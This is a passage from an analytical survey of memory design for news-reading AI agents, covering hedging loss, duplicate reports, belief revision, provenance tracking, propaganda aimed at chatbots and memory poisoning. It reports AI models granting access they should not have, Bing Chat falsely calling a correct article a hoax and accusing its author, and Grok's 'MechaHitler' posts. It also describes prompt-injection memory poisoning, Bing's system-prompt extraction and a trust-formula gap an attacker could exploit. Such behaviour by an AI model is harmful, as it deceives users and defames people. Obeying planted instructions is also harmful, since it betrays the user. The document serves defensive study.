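Software can compare a record with its source and look for missing qualifiers. Kwon's word list found 94% of the negations in a set of test sentences but only 49% of the attributions in political news articles, because English has so many ways to show who said something. On a sample of 200 sentences, a language model found 60% of the attributions and the word list found 45%.

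Agents act differently when a stored claim loses a word like "probably". *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gave five models a false note about the role of someone called Alice and asked them to decide on her requests for access. With the note "Alice's clearance is admin", every model gave her access she shouldn't have had in 81% of cases. Attributing the claim to a user made a large difference for only one model, which still granted access in 47% of cases. With "Alice is probably an admin", the figure fell to between 0% and 40%. The models responded to how confident the sentence sounded and mostly ignored where it came from. Most of them also treated "reportedly" like a plain statement, which is a problem for agents that read the news, where the word often marks unconfirmed claims.

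One remedy is to store the qualifiers in labelled fields. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and certainty in labelled fields and the other with the same information in brackets after the claim. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Labels helped least when two sources disagreed about a claim, as they do about the cause of the ferry accident.

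Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification more than two thirds of the time. A safer design would keep the source and certainty in separate database columns that the summarising model can't rewrite, and reattach them whenever the software retrieves the claim.

### Counting one report several times

In the access experiment, three of the models could also look up Alice's role in a reliable directory, and they made no wrong grants. But a second source helps only if it adds information of its own.

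Suppose an agent gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report of the claim is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, so three of them give

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 16,$$

or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If all three are copies of one agency report, the copies would have appeared whether or not the agency was right. Only the original counts, and the odds are

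$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1,$$

or 1 to 1, which is 50%. An agent that counts the copies as confirmations is nearly certain of something that is as likely to be false as true.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies fell outside it. Of 150 matching pairs they labelled with the help of an AI assistant, 52 were agency reports, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated material, 8 were press releases, one came from a site that republishes other outlets' articles, and 27 were false matches.

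They also tested whether models count copies as evidence. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so their only evidence was the reports in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of these claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
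| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Copies of a claim led the two small models to accept it, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, answering "false" to most of the claims even though a single source is no evidence against a claim. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, it chose that every time.

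The software can instead remove copies before the model sees them. In a simulated news stream with false claims inserted into real articles, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when it was given all the reports. When it was given one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the copied claims and 14% of those that a model had reworded. The filter also reduced the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. With Llama 3.2, acceptance of false claims fell about as much, but acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

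Reworded copies are hard to find. The usual method, comparing word sequences, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions rewritten by language models. Metales and colleagues therefore checked whether a later report contains any new names, since a reporter who gathered information separately usually mentions people or places missing from the first report. This worked well on the models' rewrites but identified only 17% of the derived articles that newspapers had produced themselves. An agent can't rely on the text to show where a report came from, so it should store the agency credit whenever an article has one.

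Many reports are only partly independent of each other. For example, two reporters from one agency may interview different passengers but rely on the same port official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how strongly such reports should count as evidence. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and the dependence $\delta$ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. The last column shows how confident an agent should be in a claim after reading three agreeing reports from one source, if it started at 50%.

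| Dependence $\delta$ | Worth in independent reports | Probability after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors are independent) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

The rule "count each source once" is right only in the bottom row. Shao and colleagues gave this rule to four models that also had all the information needed to work out the correct probability. In the cases with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule perfectly, and their answers got worse. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse in those cases, but they improved with exact copies. A memory should therefore store how two reports are related and keep both, so that the agent can decide how much the second one adds.

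The same mistake can arise among agents. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents that read one shared feed and then voted on a rumour accepted it more than half the time, and that a judge with access to the original material did no better. It recommends that summaries passed between agents mark which connections an agent added itself.

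### Withdrawing a conclusion when its reason fails

On Wednesday the supersession rule retires the record of the collision, but not the conclusions the agent drew from it. Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with what he called a truth maintenance system. According to his later summary, such a system records the reasons for each belief and uses them to trace the consequences of a change.

In Doyle's system a belief can have several justifications. Each one lists the beliefs $I$ that must hold and the beliefs $O$ that must not. If $J(b)$ is the set of justifications for belief $b$, then the system accepts $b$ when at least one of them works:

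$$b \text{ is in} \iff \text{for some } (I,O) \in J(b), \text{ all of } I \text{ are in and none of } O \text{ is in}.$$

The system also rules out circular support, so two beliefs can't justify each other. When it stops accepting a belief, it checks every belief that depended on it, then every belief that depended on those.

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent wrote a one-line summary of the accident. It also put the chance of the transport minister resigning at 10%, because a collision made the captain look responsible. The table shows how Wednesday's article affects each belief.

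| Belief | Reasons | After Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's report blamed a collision | The stored report | Stands |
| A collision caused the accident | Monday's report, unless investigators reject it | Withdrawn |
| The accident killed 19 people | Tuesday's report, unless the agency corrects it | Withdrawn |
| "A collision killed 19 people" (summary) | The collision and the toll of 19 | Withdrawn |
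| The minister has a 10% chance of resigning (forecast) | The collision | Withdrawn |

After withdrawing the forecast, the agent has no prediction either way on the minister's resignation until it makes a new one that accounts for the engine fire. It could do that on Wednesday, a day before the resignation.

This scheme does not fit forecasts perfectly. If the prime minister had also publicly backed the minister, the forecast would have had a second reason. Doyle's rule would keep the belief if the second reason was enough by itself, but the figure of 10% was based on both reasons and would need recalculating.

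A rival view is that an agent revising its beliefs should ignore their history, change as little as possible, and keep any belief that fits with the rest. The agent then doesn't have to store its reasons. But an engine fire doesn't contradict a 10% chance of resignation, so the agent would keep that forecast.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured what happens when an agent's memory lacks such links. Their agent publishes software and similar items only if they pass a check, which it may skip if its memory holds an earlier pass. Long after a software library passes, a user mentions that a security key has been revoked. The user names only the key, but the library depends on it through another component.

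The agent published 62% of the items that should have failed for this kind of reason when its memory stored facts separately. A context window big enough for the whole store only reduced this to 25%. The researchers' system, Tether, adds a field to each stored result that lists the items it depends on. Before the agent reads a result, the software follows these links through the entire store and changes "passed" to "unknown" if anything they lead to has failed. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the bad items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

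Tether works because an agent can usually see the reasons for a conclusion when it writes the conclusion down, while the news that undermines those reasons arrives later and elsewhere. When the researchers put the dependencies in a different conversation from the results, the share of bad items rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. A news agent would often be in this position. For example, it may make its forecast and learn only weeks later that the minister had approved the ship's engines.

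The links can also be wrong. Doyle's reasons came from programs that recorded each inference as they made it, but a language model's explanation of its conclusion may not match what changed its answer. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) proposes testing such explanations by removing the evidence and running the model again. If the agent still gives the minister 10% without the record of the collision, the forecast didn't depend on that record. *TRACE* (2026) guards against the software withdrawing too much. A model freely suggests possible dependencies, and a second step checks each one against the original observations, because two records on the same topic may have nothing else in common.

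A withdrawn record can still be useful as history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give every record one of four states: active, in need of verification, historical only, or superseded. In the ferry example, the collision record would be superseded, the summary would need verification, and a decision based on the summary would be historical only. On 300 test questions, their system gave 3 wrong answers, compared with 11 when they switched off the step that passes changes along the links. That difference could be due to chance, and people had supplied all the links.

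### Passing distrust from record to record

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records links automatically, without asking the model for its reasons. Ouyang and Hou designed it to stop an attack in which an agent reads a malicious web page, summarizes it, and weeks later acts on the summary as if it were the agent's own knowledge.

Every record has a trust level from 0 to 3. Anything the user writes gets 0, and anything from the open web gets 3. Records the agent derived from other records get 1 if those were trustworthy and 2 if they weren't. A digital signature covers the whole record, so nobody can change its level unnoticed.

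The records form a graph. If record $p$ was in the context window when the agent wrote record $c$, the software draws a link from $p$ to $c$ with a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version every link has weight 1. In another, a second model estimates how much $p$ influenced $c$. The level of the new record is then

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p),$$

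where the maximum runs over all records that were in view, and $\mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]$ is 1 if the link is stronger than the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The new record thus takes the worst level among its strong links.

Suppose the agent summarises an anonymous web page about the ferry, at level 3, together with a note from the user, at level 0. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.3, the summary gets level 3. The agent may still use the summary to answer questions, but if it tries to send money or an email based on it, the software refuses or asks the user.

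Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks on an agent that always obeys a malicious record unless a defence stops it. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that wrote records under an unknown name. MemLineage stopped all three attacks and blocked none of the four harmless tasks.

Tests with real models gave similar results but included few trials. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did. In six banking tasks where the agent was told to trust whatever its tools returned, the attack succeeded six times without MemLineage and never with it.

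Tracing adds very little computing time. Writing a record takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved records takes about 0.7, while a call to a large model takes 100 to 1,000.

Ouyang and Hou admit that the formula has a weakness. If no link is stronger than $\tau$, there are no values to take the maximum of, and the system labels the new record as trusted. An attacker can exploit this by making the malicious page's influence look weak, but it can also happen without an attacker. Suppose the agent summarises a page, then summarises the summary, and so on, and the estimated link weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time. The fifth link has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With $\tau = 0.3$, the system labels the fifth summary as trusted although everything in it came from the web.

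An operator can make "untrusted" the default instead, though no setting can recover a link that the software never recorded. A strict version refused sensitive actions based on records without any links. This closed one of the gaps, but it also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, a direct reminder from the user.

For a news agent, the trust levels are also too coarse. Nearly everything it stores comes from the web, so a careful news agency and an anonymous page both get level 3, and nearly every summary inherits that level. The graph may be more useful than the labels. On Wednesday, the agent could use it to list every record it wrote while the collision was in its context. Some of those records wouldn't depend on the collision, since the agent doesn't use everything in its context, but it would have a short list to review.

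### When the publisher changes the article

A correction may arrive as a new article, but publishers also revise old articles at the same web address. *NewsEdits* (2022) holds 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets, published between 2006 and 2021. The median article had two updates, and the number varied by outlet. Many updates only change the style or add background. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) used trained models to classify updates and found the highest levels of factual updates in politics and sports.

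An agent that reads each article once will therefore often hold an early version and miss the corrections.

There is little evidence that memory systems recheck the sources of the claims they store. Kwon tested Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, and both updated Alice's role when the conversation they were storing included the correction. When her role changed somewhere else, both kept the old one in all four test conversations, and the agent wrongly granted 69% and 75% of her requests, respectively. *MemShift* (2026) found only one memory format, MIF, that can record which version of a document a memory came from. The field is optional, and MIF has no rule that invalidates a memory when its source document changes.

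The software could fetch pages again to check whether they have changed. MemLineage stores a hash of the original document, a short code computed from its contents that changes if a single letter does. Comparing hashes shows that a page has changed but not whether the change matters, so the next step is to look for the passage that supports the claim. If the sentence giving the toll of 19 is gone, the record needs review. If the whole page is gone, the publisher may have retracted the article or just moved it.

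An agent that reads 2,800 new articles a day and checks each one daily for a week makes 19,600 fetches a day. It could avoid most of those by checking only the articles that its open forecasts and decisions rely on.

Updates also take time to spread through an agent's memory. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, notes that a question asked during an update may draw on both a revised fact and an old summary. The agent could then report an engine fire in one sentence and a collision in the next.

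### History against deletion

An agent's operator sometimes has to delete old records, despite the reasons given so far in this section for keeping them. Suppose that on Monday several outlets name the ferry's captain and blame him for the collision. On Wednesday investigators clear him, and he asks for everything that connects him with the accident to be erased.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions for freedom of expression and for archives in the public interest. How it applies to an agent's memory of the news would depend on who runs the agent and why. Courts have had to weigh privacy against freedom of expression for newspapers too. In 2023, in *Hurbain v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order for the newspaper Le Soir to anonymise the online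 archived version of an old article about a fatal road accident.

Ding and colleagues say that a persistent memory should preserve provenance, and that deleting a record should extend to every record derived from it. MemLineage prioritises preserving history. When the operator deletes a record, the system keeps the original log entry and adds a marker with the reason, so that nobody can quietly remove an inconvenient record.

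The two demands are partly compatible, because MemLineage's log entries are hashes of a record's identifier and signature and don't contain its text. An operator could destroy the text and keep the log entry as proof that a record existed. If the system encrypted the text, destroying the key would also make backup copies unreadable. But without the text as evidence, nobody could check whether Tuesday's forecast had been reasonable. The operator would also have to keep the captain's name out of the stated reason for the deletion.

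Provenance also helps with deletion. A search for the captain's name would miss a forecast that the minister was safe "because the crew was at fault", since it doesn't name him, but provenance links would lead to it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* adds that deletion has to cover cached copies as well as the source and derived records.

Complete erasure could also harm the captain. Monday's articles may still be online, and an agent with no memory of them could read one next month and store the accusation again as news. The agent could instead keep an anonymous note that early reports blamed a member of the crew for a collision and that investigators rejected this on Wednesday. The note shouldn't mention the captain's job, which would identify him because the ship had only one captain. If an old article turns up later, the agent can recognise the rejected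 explanation without having kept his name.

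## False reports and sites written for AI readers

A record can name its source, quote the supporting passage and give the right date, and still be false because the article was wrong. The agency that reported 19 deaths on the ferry had miscounted. Other false reports start as rumours or jokes, and some come from organisations that publish propaganda in bulk in the hope that AI systems will find it. Any of these can mislead an agent that accepts the article as true, even if the article contains no hidden instructions, which are a separate kind of attack.

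### Rumours, jokes and machine-written articles

In late October 2026, days before the American midterm elections, a video accused a candidate in Texas of sexual misconduct. Fact-checkers found the accusation baseless and the video probably altered with AI. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation. When NewsGuard repeated the test after the debunking had spread, the same tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said reliable information had been scarce during the first test.

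These tools can search the web for each question, so a correction published online can improve their answers, but it doesn't always. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked about false claims circulating online and got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

Satire can mislead an agent even when it comes from a reputable source. In June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that the answer quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were reporting. A record made from that answer would name a national broadcaster as its source but would not show that the segment was comedy.

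Willison (2023), a programmer's blog post, describes a longer chain from March 2023. Someone joked on the discussion site Hacker News that Google had shut down its chatbot Bard, and someone else used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. When a user asked Bard when it would be shut down, Bard cited the joke and answered that it already had been. The user tweeted the exchange, a news outlet wrote about the tweet, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then cited the outlet's article as evidence that Bard had been shut down.

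People also deliberately fill websites with text meant for chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a site that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. The reports totaled more than half a million words, and none had a named author. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site under subcontracts from the Israeli government worth nearly a million dollars. Some of the reports' claims may have been accurate, but an agent that recorded the supposed think tank as an independent source would have been wrong about who was behind them.

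### The Pravda network

The best-known operation of this kind is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites with no connection to the newspaper. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them, and The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

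In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. Its researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The network's articles could influence a chatbot if a developer includes them in a model's training data, or if a search returns them when a user asks a question. The network's size and lack of readers fit the theory, but they don't show that the tactic works.

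At 3.6 million articles a year, the Pravda network published about 9,800 a day, three and a half times as many as *FutureSim*'s collection gained a day from its 141 sources. An agent that collected articles from anywhere on the web could read more from Pravda than from all other sources combined. One that read only a chosen list of outlets would see none of Pravda's articles directly, but could still pick up the same claims from an outlet that repeated them.

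### Do chatbots repeat the propaganda?

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) and many other articles reported the results, often as evidence that the network's effort to influence chatbots had worked.

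*Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article in Al Jazeera, criticizes NewsGuard's method. It says that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts, so others cannot repeat the test. It also says that two thirds of the prompts either presented the falsehood as fact or tried to provoke the chatbot into repeating it, and that NewsGuard counted some answers as disinformation even though they included a warning that the claim was unverified.

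In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion, a researcher describes tests in which chatbots cited more Russian propaganda as the questions became more biased. We can therefore learn something from NewsGuard's prompts about people who already believe a false story or want help spreading it, but not about how often an ordinary user would meet one.

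*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) describes an independent test with very different results. On 22 April 2025 the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known false claims that major outlets had debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

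Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini gave about two thirds of those. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), 14 on NewsGuard's prompts and 20 on the obscure stories. The researchers conclude that the likely cause is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a subject returns Pravda because little else is available.

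This is good evidence about citations, but weaker evidence about where the false answers came from. Only 4 of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from a different website or the model's training data, or the model could have made them up, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations. Thirteen prompts are also too few to represent the range of Russian propaganda.

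Grooming and data voids can also occur together. A network that publishes thousands of articles on subjects nobody else covers fills data voids, whether or not it chose the subjects for that reason. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web repeat it. The researchers themselves mention that someone may create a void deliberately.

They reassure ordinary users that the problem arises only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. This applies less well to an agent that reads the news all day. If its feed includes such a site, the obscure story arrives without anyone asking about it, and the agent may store it before any reliable outlet has covered the subject.

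### Why the rates differ so much

NewsGuard also runs regular audits of false claims in the news from any source. The table lists some of these audits alongside the tests of state propaganda.

| Test | Date | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, Pravda stories | March 2025 | Repeated the story | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | Supported the claim | 5% |
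| NewsGuard, claims in the news | August 2025 | Repeated the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, claims in the news | January 2026 | Repeated the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, state propaganda | July 2026 | Didn't fully debunk the claim | About 25% |

The August 2025 figure comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which reports a rise from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because they had begun to search the web. NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, non-responses and debunks, so the share of debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

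The monthly figures also vary a lot by chance. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), the audit for June 2025, found false information in 94 of 330 answers and a failure rate of 40% when non-responses were included. In July the failure rate was 25% (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). NewsGuard attributed the high June rate to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran. This is plausible, since early reports are often wrong or missing.

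But the audits of 11 chatbots use only about ten false claims each, and a claim that fools one chatbot is more likely to fool another. If $n$ answers are spread over claims with $m$ answers each, and the correlation between answers on the same claim is $\rho$, the standard error of a rate $p$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With $n = 330$, $m = 33$ and $p = 0.3$, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points if all the answers are independent, and almost 7 points if answers about the same claim have a modest correlation of 0.2. In the second case, the fall from 40% to 25% is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of claims could explain it.

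NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the rate for January 2026, when the company tested 11 chatbots on ten claims. The public summary of the May 2026 round gives no rate, so the most recent test with a full description is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. They wrote one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, then put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in mid-July.

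The chatbots debunked the stories in about three quarters of their answers. Under NPR's strict standard, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did only part of this was classed as muddled and counted as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and warned several paragraphs later that it could find no official confirmation.

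NPR also compared how often each tool failed completely, meaning that the user saw nothing that challenged the story. Chatbots did so less often than the first page of search results, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google replied that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context. Both points are fair, and the first applies to every test in the table.

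Morgan Wack, one of the researchers NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. This supports the data-void explanation. Together, the results suggest that chatbots handle widely debunked propaganda fairly well but do worse on stories that reliable outlets have ignored or not yet covered.

### How assistants handle ordinary news

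False stories are a small part of the news, but an assistant can also turn a true report into a false answer. In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested for this in late May and early June 2025 by putting 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. In these, the cited source didn't support the claim, the assistant gave no source, or it made a wrong or uncheckable statement about where the information came from. Accuracy problems affected 20% and missing context 14%, and many answers had more than one problem. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. Without Gemini,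 the share of answers with a significant problem would fall from 45% to about 34%.

The study counts outdated information as an accuracy problem, so it accounts for some part of the 20%. The EBU describes it as one of the most common accuracy issues. In late May 2025, three assistants still named Francis as pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Other answers named a former German chancellor and a former NATO secretary general as if they were still in office.

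Questions about death tolls were among the hardest. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. An assistant that read the whole week's coverage of the ferry could easily combine it in the same way and report that a collision had killed 17 people.

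The broadcasters graded everything in an answer, including whether each link supported its claim, so the 45% doesn't mean that nearly half of what assistants say about the news is false. Suzgun's team found much higher accuracy when they scored one fact per question and offered five possible answers. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which ordinary users wouldn't do, and the graders worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome. Their study is therefore more useful for showing what goes wrong than for estimating how often users are misled.

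The BBC had run a similar test half a year earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance.

The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, presents a Polish replication that put 60 questions to each of three assistants. It found significant problems in 46% of answers, including sourcing problems in 27% and accuracy problems in 19%. These results closely match the 2025 figures, which suggests that the earlier findings didn't depend on the particular broadcasters.

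From mid-July 2026, Full Fact in Britain asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber reports in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* that the answers were usually right but changed from day to day. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England had last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but gave the outdated answer of 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

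Two audits of chatbot answers about the November 2026 elections again show how much error rates depend on the questions and the grading. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 40% of answers, while the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1%. The news agency that carried Forum AI's figure did not give the number of questions or the scoring rules, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to what voters saw. In the nonprofit's test, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, which again suggests that changing information is a source of errors.

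### When the news is about the AI

An AI system that reads the news will sometimes read about itself. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions, including its internal name, Sydney. After Ars Technica published an article about the incident, users gave the article to Bing Chat, which could read web pages, and asked for its opinion.

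According to Ars Technica (2023), the chatbot answered that the article "is published by a biased source and is false" and accused Liu of faking his evidence. In a conversation described in Futurism's *AskBing for a Friend*, it called the article's author a liar and accused him of creating a hoax. The article was correct, and Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the instructions were genuine, according to an update to *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*.

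Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made the opposite mistake two years later by accepting what it found. On 8 July 2025, its account on the social network X published offensive posts in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally restored old instructions and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

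The posts became a meme, which then affected the newer Grok 4. By xAI's own account, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler". Removing the old instructions had stopped the original posts but not the coverage of them. xAI then changed Grok 4's instructions to require that responses not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

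Both failures happened within single conversations. If Grok 4 had saved the surname in a memory store, changing its instructions would not have deleted it. If Bing Chat had had a memory, it might have stored the claim that a certain journalist invents stories, and then discounted that journalist's reports on other subjects. An agent would do better to take facts about itself, such as its name and version, from its developer's settings. It could still store news about itself, but as a report of what a named system did on a certain date.

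### What a memory store changes

The chatbot tests in this section examined answers to individual questions, mostly from systems that could search the web. None planted a false report in one session and checked for its effects in a later one. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions measured whether answers changed but didn't test what the chatbots remembered. The closest evidence is Kwon's experiment, in which models usually acted on the false note about Alice's access rights when it sounded confident, though that note was unrelated to the news.

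Falsehoods will probably last longer in an agent's stored memory. Copilot's answer about the Texas candidate improved after fact-checkers published an article on the accusation. An agent that stored the accusation on the first day would keep it until it updated that record. For that to happen, the article would have to be in the agent's feed, and the software would have to match it to the accusation. Some rumours are also too minor for anyone to debunk.

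Uncorrected falsehoods can therefore accumulate. If an agent stores $f$ false claims a day and later corrects a share $c$ of them, the number still uncorrected after $t$ days is about

$$F = f(1-c)\,t.$$

Suppose the agent reads 2,800 articles a day, stores one false claim per 1,000 articles, and eventually corrects 80% of those claims. After a year it would still hold about 200 false claims. These rates are only illustrative, but the total keeps growing unless the agent also removes or rechecks old claims. For example, it could mark a claim from a single source as unconfirmed and stop using it if no independent report appears within a week. This would also discard some true stories that only one outlet covered.

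A store also makes some falsehoods easier to recognise. A single report from the fake think tank looks like an ordinary web page, but an agent with dated records could notice that the site had published 73 reports in two days. It could also notice that no other outlet had confirmed a dramatic claim after it had circulated for a month on sites that copy one another.

Over a longer period, the agent could keep a tally of how often each source's claims turned out to be right. If 17 of the last 20 claims it could check from one site were false, it would have good reason to doubt the next. But a propaganda site can earn a good record by republishing accurate sports results and weather reports alongside its political stories, so the agent would need separate tallies for different subjects. Claims in a data void wouldn't count towards any tally, because the agent would have nothing to check them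 against.

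## Web pages that plant entries in an agent's memory

A web page can mislead an agent with false claims, but it can also contain text that tries to direct the agent. Researchers call it prompt injection when a model treats text in a document as an instruction, though its user never gave it. If the agent has no memory, the effect usually ends with the session. In one form of memory poisoning, the text leads the agent to store a record, and the effect can return weeks later, when the page is no longer in the context window.

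Suppose that on Monday the agent reads a page about ferry safety. Text on the page that human visitors don't notice leads the agent to record in its memory that its user trusts the ferry company's press office above all other sources. There is no visible effect until Thursday, when the user asks what caused the ferry accident. The software then retrieves the record, and the agent gives the company's account instead of the investigators'.

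### Three stages that all have to succeed

A model receives the user's request, the web page and any retrieved memories as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists this among nine weaknesses that make memory poisoning possible. Another is that agents typically store whatever the model selects, with no further check. In a later session, the planted record looks like the agent's own knowledge.

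For the attack to work, the agent has to store the record, the software has to retrieve it in a later session, and the model has to act on it. The probability of all three is

$$P = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 51% of the time. The success rate for a single stage therefore overstates the danger, as do tests under favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, MINJA, had storage rates above 95% and success rates mostly above 70%, but largely in idealised settings.

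### How often assistants store and use planted records

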